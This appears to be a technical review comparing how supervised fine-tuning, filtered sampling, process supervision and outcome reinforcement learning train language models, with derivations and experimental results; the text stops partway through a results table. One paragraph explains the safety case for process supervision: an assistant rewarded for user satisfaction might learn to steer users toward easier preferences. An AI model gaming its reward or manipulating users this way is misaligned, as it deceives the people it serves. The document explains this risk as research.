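# Capability under imitation, filtered sampling, step-level supervision and outcome reinforcement learning: the measured comparisons

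## The training targets and how they are compared

A large language model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. It acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, in post-training, to follow instructions, solve problems or operate software. Post-training needs a target, which is a rule that determines which outputs should become more likely. Developers can train the model to copy worked solutions, or let it attempt problems by itself and reward it whenever the final answer is right. Researchers have compared these and several intermediate targets on the same models and tasks, mostly in mathematics, coding and tool use.

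### Six procedures on one problem

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that can illustrate each procedure. Tyrion changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? The answer is 12.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from a written solution, say "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, and 6 × 2 = 12 over two days". The training program shows the model the problem and the solution so far, reads off the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. It does this for every token. In symbols, it minimises the loss

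$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ the reference solution, $D$ the collection of such pairs and $\pi_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$. If the model gives probability 0.5 to the "6" that follows "3 × 2 =", that token adds about 0.69 to the loss. At probability 0.99 it adds 0.01. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, relate this to behaviour cloning, an older name for learning by copying an expert.

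The SFT loss does not depend on whether the answer is right. A solution that counts six outings over two days, at two masks each, is as good as the reference, but the loss does not reward it because it is not in the data. The model also trains only on continuing the reference text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes, so its errors can compound over a long task.

Best-of-n does not change the model's parameters. The model writes n solutions, choosing tokens with some randomness, and a verifier or a reward model (a model that predicts how good a solution is) scores them. The system returns the solution with the highest score. During training, a program can check each solution against the known answer. A user with a new problem has no known answer, so best-of-n in deployment usually needs a learned scorer or tests that a program can run. The model must also generate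 n solutions for every new problem.

Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) uses the same sampling to produce training data. The model attempts each training problem many times, a verifier discards the attempts that do not end in the right answer, and SFT runs on the rest. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses "RFT" for "reinforcement fine-tuning", which is a different method.

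Expert iteration repeats the RFT cycle, each time sampling from the newest model. Problems that the first model almost never solved can enter the training data in later rounds. Uesato and colleagues ran five rounds and kept the best model. They called the procedure reinforcement learning, so "RL" in an older results table may mean what others would call repeated, filtered imitation.

Process supervision gives feedback on each step. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a model's solution beside the reference and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that is false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake count as correct and the rest as incorrect. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict these labels for new solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a PRM for best-of-n.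 They multiplied its probabilities that each step is correct and picked the solution with the highest product. They did not train the model that wrote the solutions on these scores. In one experiment, however, Uesato and colleagues drew 96 candidates for each step, continued from the one the PRM scored highest, and then fine-tuned the model on the finished solutions.

In the mask problem, step-level feedback can catch an error that a check on the final answer misses. One of the models that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers computed six masks a day correctly, then wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", and multiplied 6 by 2 to get the correct answer, 12. Suppose a PRM gives the solution's two steps probabilities of 0.98 and 0.10. Their product is about 0.10, compared with 0.95 for an error-free solution with steps at 0.98 and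 0.97.

Outcome reinforcement learning (outcome RL) has the model attempt the problem, rewards the final result, and updates the model on failures as well as successes. A common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced. The model makes a group of $G$ rollouts (complete attempts) at one problem, and each rollout $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. Its advantage is

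$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of every token in a rollout whose advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the model and often penalizes drift from a reference model.

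In this example, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also assumes. If two answers in a group of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$.

| Rollouts | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Weight in RFT | GRPO advantage | First wrong step |
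|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 a day, 12 in two days | 12 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | none |
| 2 | 6 a day, "2 days in a day", 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 | second |
| 3, 4, 5 | 6 a day, forgets the second day | 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | second |
| 6, 7 | adds 2 and 3, so 5 a day | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | first |
| 8 | 6 a day, multiplies by 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | second |

GRPO reinforces the nonsensical second rollout exactly as much as the sound one. Rollouts 3, 4, 5 and 8 got their first step right, but GRPO lowers the probability of that step along with the rest. These credit errors tend to average out over many groups because correct first steps occur more often in rollouts that succeed, though the averaging requires many samples.

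*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantage estimate varies with the group size and with the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root would give 1.62 and −0.54 here. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation also gives lopsided groups larger advantages. A lone success among eight receives 2.65, while each of four successes among eight receives 1.00. If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

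GRPO can also take step-level rewards. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a PRM scores every step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. A step therefore gets credit for what follows it, unlike in myopic training, which credits an action only with its immediate reward.

### What changes from target to target

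One formula in *DeepSeekMath* covers most of these methods. Each of them moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} w(q,o,t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\Big],$$

where $q$ is a question, $o$ an output, $\mathcal{D}$ the source of the outputs and $w$ a weight. For SFT the weight is always 1 and the outputs come from a reference set. For RFT the weight is 1 for correct outputs and 0 for the others, and the outputs come from the starting model. Expert iteration keeps those weights and refreshes the outputs each round. For GRPO the weight is the advantage, apart from the penalty term. Expert iteration and GRPO are thus closer relatives than their names suggest. GRPO differs in giving failures a negative weight, in scaling the weight by how the rest of the group did, and usually in drawing new samples far more often.

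| Target | Who writes the solutions | Use of failed attempts | What the feedback depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | a person or another model | there are none | agreement with the reference, token by token |
| Best-of-n | the model, at the time of use | the scorer passes over them | a score for the whole attempt |
| RFT | the starting model, once | training drops them | the final result |
| Expert iteration | the newest model, each round | training drops them | the final result |
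| Process supervision | usually the model itself | their sound steps still count as sound | each step |
| Outcome RL | the current model, continually | they push probabilities down | the final result |

In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort methods by the second column alone. Training is on-policy if the current model produced the data and off-policy if anything else did, including an earlier version of the same model. SFT on reference solutions is off-policy and GRPO is on-policy. RFT starts with the model's own text but becomes off-policy as soon as the parameters change. The columns can vary independently, as in on-policy distillation, where a teacher model grades every token of the student's own rollouts.

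Safety researchers care about these differences because they affect how well people can understand what training rewards. Ought's 2022 post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argued that outcome measures are proxies for what designers want, and that capable enough systems will eventually find unwanted ways of scoring well on them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction, which might learn to steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead grade each action by itself, the action earns no reward for a later shift in preferences. Targets nearer to imitation keep behaviour close to what people have demonstrated or understood. They may also produce a weaker model, a loss of capability that the field calls an alignment tax. The size of this loss matters because, as Lightman and colleagues point out, pressure to deploy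 the most capable model can stop developers from adopting a safer method that produces a weaker one.

Imitation in these experiments usually means copying a stronger model or a reference solution, and seldom a record of what a person did, although definitions of SFT usually refer to demonstrations by human experts. Jiang and colleagues report that researchers typically prompt a larger model to write the reasoning that a smaller one will copy, and that over 2023 to 2025 researchers moved from commercial models behind an interface towards open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Even the human-written solutions in GSM8K are finished answers, not recordings of someone working. Copying a stronger model weakens the link to the safety argument, because if the teacher got its skill from outcome RL, the student inherits behaviour that outcome RL shaped, and its score partly reflects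 the teacher's training.

### What a comparison can hold fixed

A matched comparison trains copies of one base model on different targets and keeps as much else equal as possible: the prompts, the verifier, the number of rollouts, the number of training tokens, and the test-time computation. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, held some of these factors equal when comparing RFT with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, using synthetic counting problems with one integer answer. Both methods had the same verifier, the same length limit and, in each pair, the same prompts. On two of the three prompt sets, each method also drew 19,200 rollouts.

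RFT and GRPO then differ in how they use the rollouts. On prompts of mixed difficulty, RFT kept 7,961 correct rollouts and trained on them several times, for 1,992 updates on 15.9 million tokens. GRPO trained on all 19,200 rollouts once, for 300 updates on 23.0 million tokens. On easy prompts, where most attempts succeed, RFT trained on more tokens than GRPO, 47.2 million against 12.4 million. Because discarding failures is part of RFT, Chaudhry could have equalised the tokens only by cutting GRPO's rollouts or by changing how many times RFT trained on its correct ones. Two methods that use the same rollouts differently will not, in general, match on rollouts, tokens and updates at once, which is why no study matches all three.

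The tuning was also deliberately unequal. RFT's settings were chosen using 27 trial runs, while GRPO used one recipe, taken almost entirely from an earlier paper. Poor tuning of RFT is therefore unlikely to explain GRPO's lead, but the comparison doesn't show how large the lead would be if GRPO had been tuned as thoroughly.

Test-time computation can affect the comparison more than any of this. With a single greedy attempt per problem (the model always takes its most probable token), the SFT model of Uesato and colleagues got 41.1% of answers wrong, and expert iteration guided by an outcome reward model reduced that to 31.2%. When each model drew 96 samples and the answers were weighted with an outcome reward model, the error rates were 14.8% and 12.7%, so the benefit of the extra training fell from about ten points to about two. Comparing the SFT model's result from 96 samples with the other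 model's result from a single attempt would have made plain imitation look much better.

Small mistakes in evaluation can change scores as much as the effects under study. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with selection among samples under the same weakened verifiers. It reports that a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% on held-out questions from the GSM8K training split and 44.4% on the test split. Comparing a base score from one split with a trained score from the other could therefore show a gain when the model has not changed, or hide a real one. The prompt and the method of choosing tokens also need to be the same for both scores.

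Matching can also make a comparison less realistic. Lightman and colleagues could not afford human labels for every condition they wanted to test, so for their cleanest comparison of step-level with outcome feedback, they used a large reward model instead of human annotators.

### The scores

Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate the second by drawing $n \ge k$ samples per problem, counting the $c$ correct ones, and averaging over problems:

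$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

For the eight mask rollouts, with two correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is $1 - 15/70 \approx 0.79$. The simpler estimate $1 - (1-0.25)^4 \approx 0.68$ is biased. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the samples must be independent draws and that n must be reasonably large relative to k for the estimate to be stable. Eight samples on one problem are enough for little more than an illustration. The metric also depends on the verifier's accuracy, and here it counts the rollout with two days in a day as a success.

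Pass@k equals the score of best-of-k with a perfect selector. Real selectors do worse, sometimes much worse. Codex-S, an early OpenAI coding model, solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one sample. With 100 samples, it solved 77.5% when the problems' own unit tests were used to choose the sample, and 44.5% when the system chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. A high pass@k therefore shows that the samples include good solutions, but it is weak evidence that a user would receive one.

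To compare methods across studies, it helps to have a number that does not depend on how hard the test was. The share of gain recovered is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{method's score} - \text{base score}}{\text{outcome RL's score} - \text{base score}}.$$

On one of Chaudhry's prompt sets, the base model scored 67.3%, three rounds of expert iteration reached 70.1% and GRPO reached 77.8%. Expert iteration therefore achieved 2.8 points of GRPO's 10.5-point gain, or 27%. Chaudhry reports about 30%, measured from single-round RFT at 66.9% instead of from the base model. The two percentages are close only because RFT barely changed the base model's score. The 2.8-point gain is also uncertain, because re-evaluating a model on a different machine changed scores by up to 2.3 points.

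The share depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the RL arm. If a better recipe had lifted GRPO by another five points, the same expert-iteration model would have recovered 18% instead of 27%. GRPO's reported score may be too low, because 7.6% of its test answers hit the length limit and were counted as wrong.

The comparison also depends on whether accuracy is measured with greedy decoding or sampling. Chaudhry's base model scored 67.3% with greedy decoding but only 42.5% when it sampled tokens in proportion to their probabilities. In a single control run, Chaudhry rewarded the model for stating an explicit final answer, whether or not it was correct. Sampled accuracy rose to 60.3%, compared with 70.1% to 77.1% for the GRPO models, so the control recovered at least half of their gain. Under greedy decoding, the control scored 63.7%, below the base model.

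## What theory predicts about the gap

The oldest theory that bears on the gap concerns how quickly an imitator's errors compound as tasks get longer.

### Errors that compound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied programs that learned to play a racing game and Mario Bros. by copying an expert. They showed that the performance gap between a copying program and its expert can grow with the square of the task's length.

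Suppose a task has $T$ steps and each step can cost at most 1. The copy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, measured in the situations that the expert's own actions lead to. Until its first disagreement the copy stays in those situations, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon$. After that the copy may be somewhere the demonstrations never went, and in the worst case it loses every remaining step. Its shortfall, meaning how much worse it does than the expert over the whole run, therefore satisfies

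$$\text{shortfall} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\epsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

The published bound is $T^2\epsilon$, which is looser but also allows the error rate to differ between steps.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposes changing the training data. In its algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the current copy acts, and the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the copy reached. The algorithm adds these examples to all the earlier data, retrains the copy and repeats.

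Now $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the copy itself reaches. If the copy acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes, letting the copy act for one more step matters only if the two disagree at that step, which has probability $\epsilon$. Let $u$ be the largest shortfall that one wrong action can cause when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Going from an all-expert run to an all-copy run takes $T$ of these one-step changes, so the shortfall is now at most $uT\epsilon$.

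A task is recoverable if $u$ stays small as $T$ grows. An agent can close a file it opened by mistake, but deleting the only copy of a file may lose the whole task. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's bound is no better than the old one. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the recovery argument applies to language models unless they can backtrack, since a model can't remove a token it has written. A model can still recover if it can write "that was wrong" and start the step again.

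On-policy distillation is the nearest equivalent of DAgger for language models. Outcome RL also trains the model on situations it reaches itself, but no expert supplies the right action, so DAgger's guarantee does not apply.

A simpler calculation shows the sizes involved. It assumes that errors are independent and compares a task where the first error ruins every later step with one where each error ruins only one step.

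| Steps | Reliability per step | Chance of a flawless run | Expected steps lost, no recovery | Expected steps lost, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 36.6% | 37.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 36.8% | 368 | 1.0 |

At 99.9% per-step reliability, a task ten times as long loses about 75 times as many steps if the model cannot recover from errors, and ten times as many if it can. Recovery can also make up for lower accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time and repairs nine in ten of its errors is as likely to succeed as one that is right 99.9% of the time and repairs none.

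The quadratic growth depends on counting every lost step. Most comparisons of language models give a single reward at the end for success or failure. The shortfall is then at most the chance of making any error, which is no more than $T\epsilon$. This bound grows linearly in $T$, which is still a serious loss on long tasks.

### When length stops mattering

These bounds hold $\epsilon$ fixed while $T$ grows. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, fixed the number of demonstrations instead. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

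$$\text{shortfall} \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner can choose from. The length $T$ does not appear.

In the proof, $\rho$ is the probability that the copy and the expert disagree anywhere in a run. This probability is the same whether the expert or the copy is acting, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. An error rate measured on the expert's runs therefore also holds on the copy's runs, and the shortfall is at most $R\rho$. The SFT loss sums log-probabilities over a complete demonstration, so minimising it fits the distribution of complete runs, and $\rho$ shrinks like $1/n$ at any run length.

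This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic. If $\rho$ is 5% and the errors are spread evenly, reliability per step is about 99.95% on a 100-step task and 99.995% on a 1,000-step task. Under the theorem's conditions, a model trained on the same number of longer demonstrations has to become more reliable at each step. It also sees ten times as many steps in training.

Several conditions apply, and language models meet some better than others. The total reward must not grow with length, which holds if a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If every step can earn a reward, the shortfall grows linearly with $T$. The steps must also share parameters, as they do in a language model, where the same network produces every token. A separate policy for each step would add another factor of $T$.

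The hardest condition to meet is that the learner must be able to represent the expert. A small model may be unable to represent a much larger one, or a person who knew things that are not in the text. If even the best available copy has some error rate $\epsilon_0$ per step, standard behaviour cloning can have a shortfall of order $RT\epsilon_0$, and more data will not remove it. Foster and colleagues observed something similar in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where the shortfall grew with length and the experts for longer sequences also needed more complex networks. Length made no significant difference in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where a longer run requires only more of the same behaviour.

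If the expert acts partly at random, as a language model does when it samples tokens, the shortfall falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. It still doesn't depend on length if the total reward is bounded.

Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert during training cannot improve on these rates for every class of policies, though it can help in particular cases. In a two-step task they constructed, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a wrong first action is easy to correct at the second step. DAgger solves the task in a few episodes, while copying from a fixed dataset needs more demonstrations as the first step becomes more complex.

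All these results compare the imitating model with the expert it copies, and a model that perfectly imitates a mediocre expert is still mediocre. Methods that filter or reward the model's own attempts are limited instead by what those attempts contain.

### What filtering can find

Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt at a problem succeeds. All of $n$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the coverage, the chance of at least one success, is

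$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Reaching 95% coverage takes nine attempts when $p = 0.3$ and 2,995 when $p = 0.001$. With eight attempts per problem, RFT would find a solution to 94% of problems with $p = 0.3$ and 0.8% of those with $p = 0.001$. The model also has little to learn from problems where $p$ is close to 1, because nearly all the kept samples show what it already does.

$p$ can fall quickly as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step right 98.8% of the time and cannot recover from errors completes a 100-step task with probability 0.3. At the same reliability, a task of about 574 steps has $p = 0.001$.

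Filtering is also more sensitive to verifier errors when success is rare. Suppose the verifier passes every correct attempt and 1% of incorrect ones. At $p = 0.3$, about 98% of the attempts it passes are correct. At $p = 0.001$, only 9% are, and SFT on that data would mostly teach wrong solutions.

Outcome RL has the same shortage of successes. At $p = 0.001$, 99.2% of GRPO groups of eight contain no success, so the model learns nothing from them. Training on easier problems may raise $p$ on the hard ones until successes appear, but expert iteration can also train on easier problems.

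For best-of-n there is also a standard formula for how far selection moves the outputs away from the base model. It uses the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new distribution's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Suppose that no two outputs have the same reward, and let $u$ be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score below a given one. For a single sample $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ its density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is then

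$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives two answers with equal probability, one of them right. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases.

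A pass/fail verifier produces many ties, so the difference matters here. If best-of-n picks at random among tied outputs and $C$ is the coverage, the exact divergence is $C\log\frac{C}{p}+(1-C)\log\frac{1-C}{1-p}$, which gives:

| n | Standard bound | Coverage, p = 0.3 | Divergence, p = 0.3 | Coverage, p = 0.001 | Divergence, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 94.2% | 0.93 | 0.8% | 0.01 |
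| 64 | 3.17 | about 100% | 1.20 | 6.2% | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | about 100% | 1.20 | 63.2% | 3.71 |

At $p = 0.3$ the change is nearly complete after eight samples, and more samples use extra compute for little gain, while at $p = 0.001$ best-of-8 behaves almost the same as the base model. Best-of-n can make an output at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the base model, so it depends heavily on what the base model already produces.

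A learned reward model adds another limit, because a larger $n$ makes it more likely that one of the outputs is one the reward model overrates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, nevertheless proved that best-of-n with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal when methods are judged by how often their output beats one from the base model. The result compares methods that only sample from the base model and score the outputs, and it assumes that the reward model ranks typical pairs of outputs well. So if best-of-n does badly in an experiment, it makes sense to check the choice of $n$ before blaming the method.

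### Filtered fine-tuning as a policy gradient

The first update of RFT can point in the same direction as the first update of outcome RL. Write the success probability on a problem as $p=\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$, where the reward $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla_\theta p=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=p\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\,\big|\,r(y)=1\big].$$

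SFT on the correct outputs moves the parameters in the direction of the last expectation. One SFT step on fresh successes is therefore a policy-gradient step (a step that follows the gradient of expected reward) with a 0/1 reward, apart from the factor $p$. That factor affects how much weight each problem gets. If the developer keeps every success, easy problems contribute more data and training raises the average of $p$. If the developer keeps the same number of successes for each problem, training raises the average of $\log p$, which gives hard problems more weight.

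Failures have weight zero in this formula. GRPO's negative weights come from subtracting a baseline, the group's average reward. For any constant $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0,$$

so subtracting a fixed baseline does not change the expected direction. Swamy and colleagues use the same fact when they note that giving every output an equal reward should leave the model where it was. With unlimited fresh samples, then, negative examples add nothing.

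When samples are few, learning from the failed ones can reduce noise in the gradient estimate. Suppose a model has two possible answers and one parameter, the log-odds of the right answer, which has probability $p$. At $p = 0.3$, subtracting the average reward, so that failures also contribute to the update, cuts the variance of a one-sample gradient estimate from 0.103 to 0.034. At $p = 0.001$ the variance hardly changes, because nearly every sample is a failure either way. Above $p = 2/3$ the subtraction makes this estimate noisier, so the average reward is a convenient baseline but not always the best one. In a real model with many possible outputs, a failed sample also identifies a specific wrong output to make less likely. Filtered training lowers the probability of wrong outputs only indirectly, by raising that of others.

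The equivalence holds for only one update, because the stored samples are off-policy after that. The baseline term then no longer averages to zero, so negative examples in the old data change the training objective as well as how noisy training is.

### Rollouts that go stale

*Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which the developer draws new rollouts only once every $S$ updates. Setting $S = 1$ gives the ordinary policy gradient, and a large $S$ resembles expert iteration. Between draws, training moves the model towards a fixed target, which is the distribution the rollouts came from with each output weighted by its reward. If rewards are 0 or 1, the target contains only the successful outputs, in their original proportions.

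Their theorems concern a bandit, a single choice among $K$ actions that each have a fixed average reward. For any fixed $S$, the model converges to the best action if it keeps getting new rollouts. The remaining gap eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates, and $S$ affects only how long the early phase lasts.

Learning can even be faster with stale rollouts than with fresh ones. Suppose the best of $K$ actions starts with a small probability $x$. Fresh updates may first shift probability to a decent action that is already common, making the best one even rarer. Wang and colleagues proved that escaping this situation takes at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ updates. With stale rollouts and $S$ of order $1/x$, it takes at most on the order of $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$, because the fixed target always raises the odds of the best action. For three actions and $x = 0.01$, these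 bounds are 10,000 and about 460 updates, ignoring constant factors.

There are two reasons for caution in applying this result to language models. First, the analysis assumes unlimited samples, so it ignores coverage. In one of the paper's examples, the best action starts at probability 0.0005, and a batch of 64 samples would contain it only 3% of the time. Second, convergence can take many refreshes. In the same example, the three actions have average rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.89, and the worst starts at a probability of about 0.9. Even if every stage fitted its target perfectly, the best action would need about 64 refreshes to become as likely as the worst, far more than the one round of RFT or three rounds of expert iteration used in practice. The result counters the objection that training on old samples must lead expert iteration to the wrong policy, but it gives no assurance about the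 short runs used in most studies.

### When checking is easier than generating

A developer can train a model on human preferences directly, using pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, or can first fit a reward model to the same pairs and then use it to score the model's new outputs. The second method adds no human information. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods produce the same model if optimisation is perfect and the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same set of functions.

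In practice, the second route, scoring new samples with the reward model, produced better post summaries than the first when both used the same data and training algorithm. The advantage stayed at 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate as the amount of preference data varied.

One proposed explanation is a generation-verification gap. For many tasks, a rule that recognises good outputs is simpler than a policy that produces them, and simple rules tend to take less data to learn. RL then only has to search the policies that are best under some simple rule, instead of all policies.

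Two experiments were designed to remove the advantage. The first cut the summaries to two words, which left almost nothing to plan, and the advantage fell to about one point at most. The second used a reward that counts overlap with a reference summary, which makes judging about as hard as writing because the judge has to know the reference. The advantage vanished, although the models still had some room to improve. These are good tests because the hypothesis could have failed either of them. However, they cover only one kind of task and fairly small models, and cutting a summary to two words changes more than the difficulty of checking it.

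The puzzle is also weaker for mathematics and code, where a program can check each new attempt against a known answer or a set of tests. These checks supply information that was not in the demonstrations, so RL with such a verifier has an advantage even if checking a solution is no simpler than producing one.

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compared verifier-free and verifier-based methods in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. A verifier-free method copies $n$ correct solutions, while a verifier-based method gets reward labels on $n$ attempts by the base model. RFT counts as verifier-free, even though a verifier chose its data, because the model learns only from the solutions that passed and never from their scores. Best-of-n with a trained scorer counts as verifier-based.

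Their reward is the number of tokens left in the budget $H$ when the model reaches the right answer, so quicker solutions score higher. They proved that any verifier-free method can have a shortfall of order $H/\sqrt{n}$, while a simple verifier-based method has a shortfall of order $H/n$. If $n$ grows in proportion to $H$, the verifier-free shortfall grows like $\sqrt{H}$ and the verifier-based one stays constant.

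The result requires two properties of the base model. Its correct solutions must vary widely in how many tokens they take, so that a model trained to imitate them learns to produce long solutions as well as short ones. It must also have a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its average, for a verifier to select. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in Llama models on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, where best-of-n reached the same accuracy as SFT with about an eighth of the test-time tokens. SFT did better on problems where the solutions varied little. The SFT model was trained on sequences that the researchers had assembled from several wrong solutions and a right one, and the experiment had no online RL arm, so it is better evidence for using a verifier than for RL in particular.

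A shortfall that grows with $H$ is consistent with the length-free bounds for imitation. The total reward here can be as large as $H$, and the expert is random. Under those conditions the bound of Foster and colleagues is also of order $H/\sqrt{n}$. Dividing by $H$, so that a perfect run scores 1, gives $1/\sqrt{n}$ for imitation and $1/n$ for verification. The verifier's advantage is then that it learns faster from data, and much of the advantage's apparent growth with length comes from a reward that increases with the number of tokens saved. Setlur and colleagues argue that a larger budget also lets the best reachable model solve new problems, which would add a gap in accuracy.

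### Predictions that experiments can test

Each prediction concerns the share of outcome RL's gain that a simpler method recovers, or the lead of one method over another.

1. **Task length.** With the same number of demonstrations at every length, and a reward only for success, imitation's shortfall should stay flat if the student can represent the teacher. It should grow if the teacher is out of reach. Growth with a teacher of the same size and knowledge would suggest that the length-free bounds miss something about language models.
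2. **Corrections on the student's own attempts.** These should help most where mistakes are reversible. Where one mistake ends the task, DAgger's bound promises no improvement over copying.
3. **Base success rate.** RFT should recover much of the gain on problems with $p$ around 0.3 and almost none where $p$ is far below $1/n$. Outcome RL with the same rollouts should stall on those problems too, unless easier ones raise $p$ first.
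4. **Refreshing the rollouts.** Expert iteration should come closer to outcome RL as it samples more often. If a gap remains when both sample equally often, negative examples and the weighting of problems are the main suspects, and their effect should be largest with few rollouts per update.
5. **Difficulty of checking.** The lead of RL over training on fixed data should be small where judging an answer takes as much knowledge as producing it, and larger on tasks that need long planning but have a simple test of success.
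6. **Variety of solutions.** SFT should do relatively well when all the demonstrations solve a problem in much the same way, and fall behind when they differ widely in length and approach.

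## Controlled experiments on mathematics and short reasoning problems

Mathematics problems suit a first test of these predictions because a program can check every answer and each attempt is short. The results seem to conflict. In an October 2026 experiment, training on a model's own filtered samples recovered at most 27% of the gain from outcome RL, whereas in most of the comparable 2025 experiments it recovered roughly three quarters or more.

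### Sampling once or a few times

Chaudhry ran the October experiment on counting problems. A problem counted as easy if the base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved it in at least six of eight attempts, as medium for two to five, and as hard for one or none. One hard problem was to take the even numbers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and find the lower of the two middle values, which is 652.

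The experiment used three sets of training prompts: 100 easy problems, 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed problems that the base model had solved at least once, but not every time, in eight attempts. Each method trained on each set with three random seeds. Before any training run, Chaudhry registered three comparisons, a prediction for each, and a rule for what would count as an effect. The rule required the difference to exceed twice the seed-to-seed standard deviation and to be in the same direction on a separate set of longer problems.

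The base model scored 67.3% on the test problems. The trained models scored as follows, with 95% intervals for the lead:

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead in points | Share of gain recovered by RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) | −20% |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) | 20% |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) | −4% |

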